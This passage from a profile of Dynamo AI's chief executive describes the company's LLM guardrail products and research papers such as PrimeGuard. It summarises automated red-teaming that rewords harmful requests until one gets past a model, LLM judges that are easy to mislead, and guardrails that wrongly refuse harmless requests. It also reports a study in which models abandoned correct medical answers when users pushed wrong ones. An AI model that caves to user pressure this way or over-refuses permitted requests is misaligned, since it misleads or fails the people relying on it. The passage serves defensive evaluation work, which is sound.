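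TechCrunch covered the round the same day in *DynamoFL raises $15.1M to help enterprises adopt 'compliant' LLMs*, also by Wiggers. In remarks that MIT News quotes from the article, Mugunthan argued that companies could not easily deal with memorisation on their own, because they would need to recruit "teams of highly specialized privacy machine learning researchers" and build a system that kept testing their models against new kinds of attack. He sold this service, so he had an interest in making the task sound difficult. But the argument fits his earlier experience, when companies that wanted federated learning had tried to hire him to build it.

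The evidence about customers comes almost entirely from the company. In the August announcement, DynamoFL said that Fortune 500 companies in finance, electronics, insurance and the car industry were already using its main technology, but did not name them. Eight months earlier, MIT CSAIL had said that such companies were testing the tool. In 2024 CSAIL named three customers: the computer maker Lenovo, the chip designer Qualcomm and the car parts supplier Aisin. These names support the claims about electronics and cars, but not those about finance and insurance. CSAIL did not say what each company had bought or when.

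## Guardrails for language models and his role at Dynamo AI since 2024

On 16 April 2024 Mugunthan announced that DynamoFL was becoming Dynamo AI, dropping the "FL" that stood for federated learning. He said private training was no longer enough for the company's customers, because generative AI had brought new compliance and security problems within the past year. A bank can train a chatbot without exposing any customer's records, but the chatbot may still make up interest rates, or users may get it to break the bank's rules. Customers therefore also had to test their models, fix the problems they found and monitor the models in use.

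The change probably had a commercial reason too, though Mugunthan did not give one. Many businesses pay to use a finished model from a company such as OpenAI and train nothing themselves, so they have no use for federated learning but can still buy tests and guardrails.

In the announcement, Dynamo AI divided its work into three products. DynamoEval tests a model before launch, DynamoEnhance reduces the risks found in testing, and DynamoGuard screens requests and answers once the model is in use. DynamoEnhance incorporated the older privacy methods, including federated learning and differential privacy.

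### One bank policy, from written rule to live guardrail

A bank might want a chatbot that explains its products but never gives tailored financial advice. A compliance officer would start by writing the rule in ordinary language, with examples of allowed and prohibited answers. For instance, the chatbot may explain what a bond fund is but may not tell a 58-year-old customer with $200,000 in savings to put half of it into one.

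The bank then uses DynamoEval for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. The software sends the chatbot many requests for personal advice and counts the answers that break the rule, say 300 out of 1,000. DynamoEval offers more than 20 tests of privacy, security and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). It also produces documentation for regulators, organised around public lists of known threats such as the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS.

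With DynamoEnhance, the bank could train the model further to decline such requests. Perhaps 50 of the 1,000 answers would still break the rule, and DynamoGuard is meant to catch those. The bank routes every request from its app through DynamoGuard, which can stop a request before it reaches the chatbot or an answer before it reaches the customer. According to Dynamo AI's *Catch AI Misuse and Failures in Real Time*, the bank can run the software on its own servers or in its private cloud. A browser extension applies the same checks when employees use ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

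The product page attributes DynamoGuard's performance partly to synthetic training data. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, describe a method of this kind, so the product probably works in a similar way. Mugunthan is one of the paper's four authors, all from the company. Their method turns a written rule into a working check in three steps:

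1. A large language model reads the policy and writes example requests, some that comply and some that do not. It labels each one and gives a reason.
2. The same model reviews its own labels and corrects those that look wrong.
3. The examples, 5,000 at most, train a much smaller model of under a gigabyte, whose only job is to label a request safe or unsafe.

The team also trained a shared model on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies. Because its training covered so many policies, the model needed fewer than 1,000 examples to learn a new one.

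O'Neill and colleagues scored the guardrails by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. On seven public datasets, their best guardrails averaged 21.62 points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o. That comparison favoured the small models because, for datasets that came with training examples, the team used some of the unsafe ones to steer the synthetic data, so the models could learn each dataset's definition of unsafe. On the company's own benchmark, the lead over GPT-4 was 5.48 points. The small models were also 14 times as fast as GPT-4, which may matter more to a bank because a guardrail has to check every message.

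Even an accurate guardrail can annoy a lot of customers. Suppose the bank's guardrail catches 95 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of the day's 10,000 requests are for tailored advice, it blocks 95 of them. But it also blocks 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests, so about five in six blocked requests are harmless. DynamoGuard lets staff review and adjust its decisions, which the bank would need to do to find out where its rule is too strict.

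Some policies depend on who is asking. Kavi Arora, then the company's head of growth, told MIT CSAIL that several financial institutions were deploying internal chatbots for portfolio managers. Dynamo AI was helping them control which kinds of insight managers at different levels could get. Enforcing a rule like that requires reliable information about the user as well as the text of the question, because the same question may be fine from a senior manager and forbidden from a junior one.

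### Whether Dynamo AI still sells federated learning

In the April 2024 announcement, Mugunthan promised to keep increasing the company's investment in federated learning. He said the company was working on leak tests for federated models and on ways to run models privately on customers' devices. Three months later, he told MIT CSAIL that he wanted his company to be "the first company that comes to anyone's mind" in privacy-preserving machine learning.

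Federated learning has since disappeared from Dynamo AI's homepage, *Manage AI Risk. Productionize Use Cases at Scale*. The page lists DynamoEval for use before launch and DynamoGuard for use after it, but doesn't mention DynamoEnhance. The company may still supply DynamoEnhance and federated learning to existing customers or on request, but it no longer leads with them.

In June 2025 Dynamo AI introduced guardrails that run on the user's device, so an employee's laptop can check a message without first sending it to a central server. This carries over an idea from Mugunthan's earlier work on federated learning, which is to keep sensitive data where it started, although the guardrails involve no training.

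### PrimeGuard

A guardrail can also consist only of instructions to an existing model. *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) presents one that needs no extra training. The other two authors are Eric Lin, who shared the lead on FedLTN, and Mugunthan, who is listed last.

Developers can list a chatbot's rules in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, but a list of fifteen prohibitions may make it less helpful with harmless questions. Manczak and colleagues called this loss the "guardrail tax". Their solution was to run the same model in two roles, as a guard that receives all the rules and as a main model that receives only the instructions to be helpful.

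The guard reads each request first. It sorts the request into one of three categories, explains its choice and writes a short tip on how to respond. The bank's chatbot would then handle requests like this:

| Customer's question | Guard's category | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| What is a bond fund? | No violation | The main model answers, with a tip that encourages it to be helpful |
| Are bonds safer than shares for someone close to retirement? | Potential violation | The guard reconsiders the request with the rules in view and writes the answer itself |
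| I have $200,000. Which of your funds should I buy? | Direct violation | The main model politely declines, following the guard's tip |

To test the system, Manczak and colleagues collected 1,741 requests that a model should refuse, covering 15 rules. One rule was to avoid tailored financial advice. The collection was deliberately hard, since 614 of the requests had already got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The team measured helpfulness separately on 200 ordinary requests, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5. These were the results for Mixtral-8x22B, the largest model in the test:

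| Method | Safe responses | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in safety training only | 60.8% | 4.170 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 77.2% | 4.140 |
| Intention analysis | 97.1% | 4.045 |
| PrimeGuard | 97.0% | 4.285 |

Intention analysis, an earlier method, prompts the model to work out what the user wants before it answers. On this test, it was just as safe as PrimeGuard but scored about a quarter of a point lower on helpfulness.

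PrimeGuard did better against an automated red-teaming program that repeatedly reworded each of 50 harmful requests, trying to find a version that worked. The program succeeded with all 50 when Mixtral had only its built-in training, 34 when it used intention analysis, and 4 when it used PrimeGuard. On the much smaller Mistral-7B, PrimeGuard had almost no advantage, with 19 attacks succeeding compared with 20 under intention analysis.

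The guardrail tax was also higher for smaller models. PrimeGuard raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous from zero to 10.4 percent. The rate for Phi-3-mini, which is smaller still, rose from 12 to 20 percent. Mixtral's rate fell from 0.8 percent to zero, but the paper's figures imply that the team used about 125 such requests, so this was a difference of one request.

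A further experiment on Mistral-7B showed why the sorting matters. When the researchers sent every request down the "potential violation" route, unsafe responses fell from 48 to 32 and false refusals from 13 to 5, but average helpfulness dropped from 4.01 to 3.5. A bank might accept that drop if it cared only about safety, but probably not if it wanted customers to use the chatbot.

PrimeGuard needs at least two passes through a large model for every request, which takes longer and costs more than a single pass. In 1 to 5 percent of cases, the guard also failed to produce output in the format the software needed, and a company using it in a commercial product would have to decide how to handle those requests.

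The safety scores came from a language model acting as judge. Manczak and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found good agreement. In a later company paper, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), Mugunthan and his co-authors found that several widely used language-model judges were easy to mislead. They warned that good test results could therefore create "a false sense of security".

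The models in the PrimeGuard tests are now out of date, and other groups have since tried to build fast guardrails that can read a new policy. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models that directly apply a policy written by the user. (DynaGuard comes from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One and is unrelated to DynamoGuard.) In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) compressed the model's reasoning about a policy into ten internal steps that it doesn't write out as text. Their guardrail ran about 11 times as fast as a comparable model that reasons in words, and its accuracy averaged 84.5 percent.

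### His views on deploying AI in companies

Mugunthan set out his general approach in a talk at the SuperAI conference in 2024. The organiser's summary, SuperAI's *Deploying Enterprise-Grade Compliant Generative AI* (2024), gives his five conditions for a company that wants to move from a pilot project to full use:

- The system is secure.
- People review its results and feed corrections back.
- It suits the company's particular use.
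- It withstands attempts to extract private data.
- It performs well enough to justify its cost.

The privacy condition comes directly from his research at MIT. The cost condition fits the company's later work on small guardrails, because a guardrail that costs as much to run as the chatbot would double the total cost.

He argued that companies need guardrails they can adapt to the rules of their own industry. A general safety filter looks for content that nearly everyone wants to block, such as threats or instructions for a crime. Advice to buy a bond fund is harmless by that standard, and licensed advisers give it every day. It is a problem only because this bank has decided that its chatbot should not give it, and a hospital would need different rules.

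Custom rules are tested by fewer people than standard filters, a disadvantage that the summary does not mention. Many users test a standard filter, so someone is likely to find its faults. Only the bank that wrote a new rule has tested it, and if the compliance officer forgot to mention pensions, the guardrail may not cover them. Dynamo AI offers an AI writing assistant to help customers fill such gaps. Mugunthan also said that legal, security, data and development teams have to work together on deployment, which would give a bank more chances to notice what is missing.

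Good evidence from medicine supports his condition about human review. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested how well language models hold on to correct medical answers. Small changes to the wording of a single question reduced accuracy by only 5.5 percent on average. But when the user suggested a wrong answer in a follow-up message, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 46.7 percent, while that of OpenAI's GPT models fell by 3.5 percent. The researchers recommended careful human oversight and testing over several messages. A bank that tested its chatbot with one question at a time could miss the same weakness.

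### The case against relying on guardrails

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski accept that guardrails catch obviously bad outputs but say they are not a complete strategy for managing risk. All three work at Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, so they have a commercial interest of their own.

Their point still holds. Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to grant loans, and the model turns down women slightly more often than men with the same finances. Each refusal is polite and gives a plausible reason, so a guardrail that screens answers one by one would not block any of them. The bank would discover the problem only by comparing thousands of decisions, and a guardrail could not then determine how the bank should make amends.

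AI agents create another difficulty because they act as well as talk. A bank's agent with permission to look up account balances breaks no rule when it checks the balance of the customer it is serving, but it does break one if it checks the balance of that customer's neighbour. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) makes the general point that whether an action complies depends on its details, the data it touches and the state of the system at the time. A guardrail that reads only the conversation lacks some of that information. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that existing guardrails also generalised poorly to policy violations that emerge over an agent's whole series of steps.

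Mugunthan does not seem to have answered this objection directly, but he would probably agree with much of it. He justified the change of name by saying that companies need testing, repairs and monitoring as well as private training, and he has never presented DynamoGuard as sufficient by itself. In November 2025 the company introduced AgentWarden, a product for AI agents, starting with tools to detect and evaluate their risks. Some of the publicity has overstated what the company's products can do. MIT CSAIL's 2024 profile described them as a platform for "hallucination-free" models, which no set of tests and guardrails can guarantee.

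### Customers, recognition and his present role

Experian, the credit reporting company, is the best-known financial name among Dynamo AI's customers. On Dynamo AI's product page, an Experian vice-president of engineering and a Lenovo executive praise the company. Dynamo AI chose these endorsements, but they show that Experian is willing to be associated with the product. It is less clear when the relationship began, because the release announcing it is dated February 2024 but uses the name Dynamo AI, which Mugunthan did not announce until April. Either the company was already using the new name with some partners or someone edited the release later.

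Lau, Dynamo AI's president and chief product officer, leads product development. On 18 September 2025, Lau appeared before a panel of the US House of Representatives. The US Army awarded the company a contract that December.

Forbes named Mugunthan and his co-founder to its 30 Under 30 Asia list in 2025. In its announcement, Dynamo AI (2025) also said that the research firm Gartner had featured the company as an "Emerging Visionary" in a guide to generative AI. The Gartner listing relies partly on vendor surveys, so it is not an independent test of how well the products work.

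Mugunthan remains chief executive. His entry in Y Combinator's directory still lists the company as DynamoFL, though the same page advertises jobs working on AgentWarden. The page gives the company's staff as 40, while MIT CSAIL reported 45 in July 2024.

Mugunthan has also continued to be listed as an author on the company's research. He is the last of four authors on PrimeGuard, *Know Thy Judge* and the 2025 paper about small guardrails. In computer science, the last place often goes to the person who leads the group, so it does not show how much of the work he did himself.
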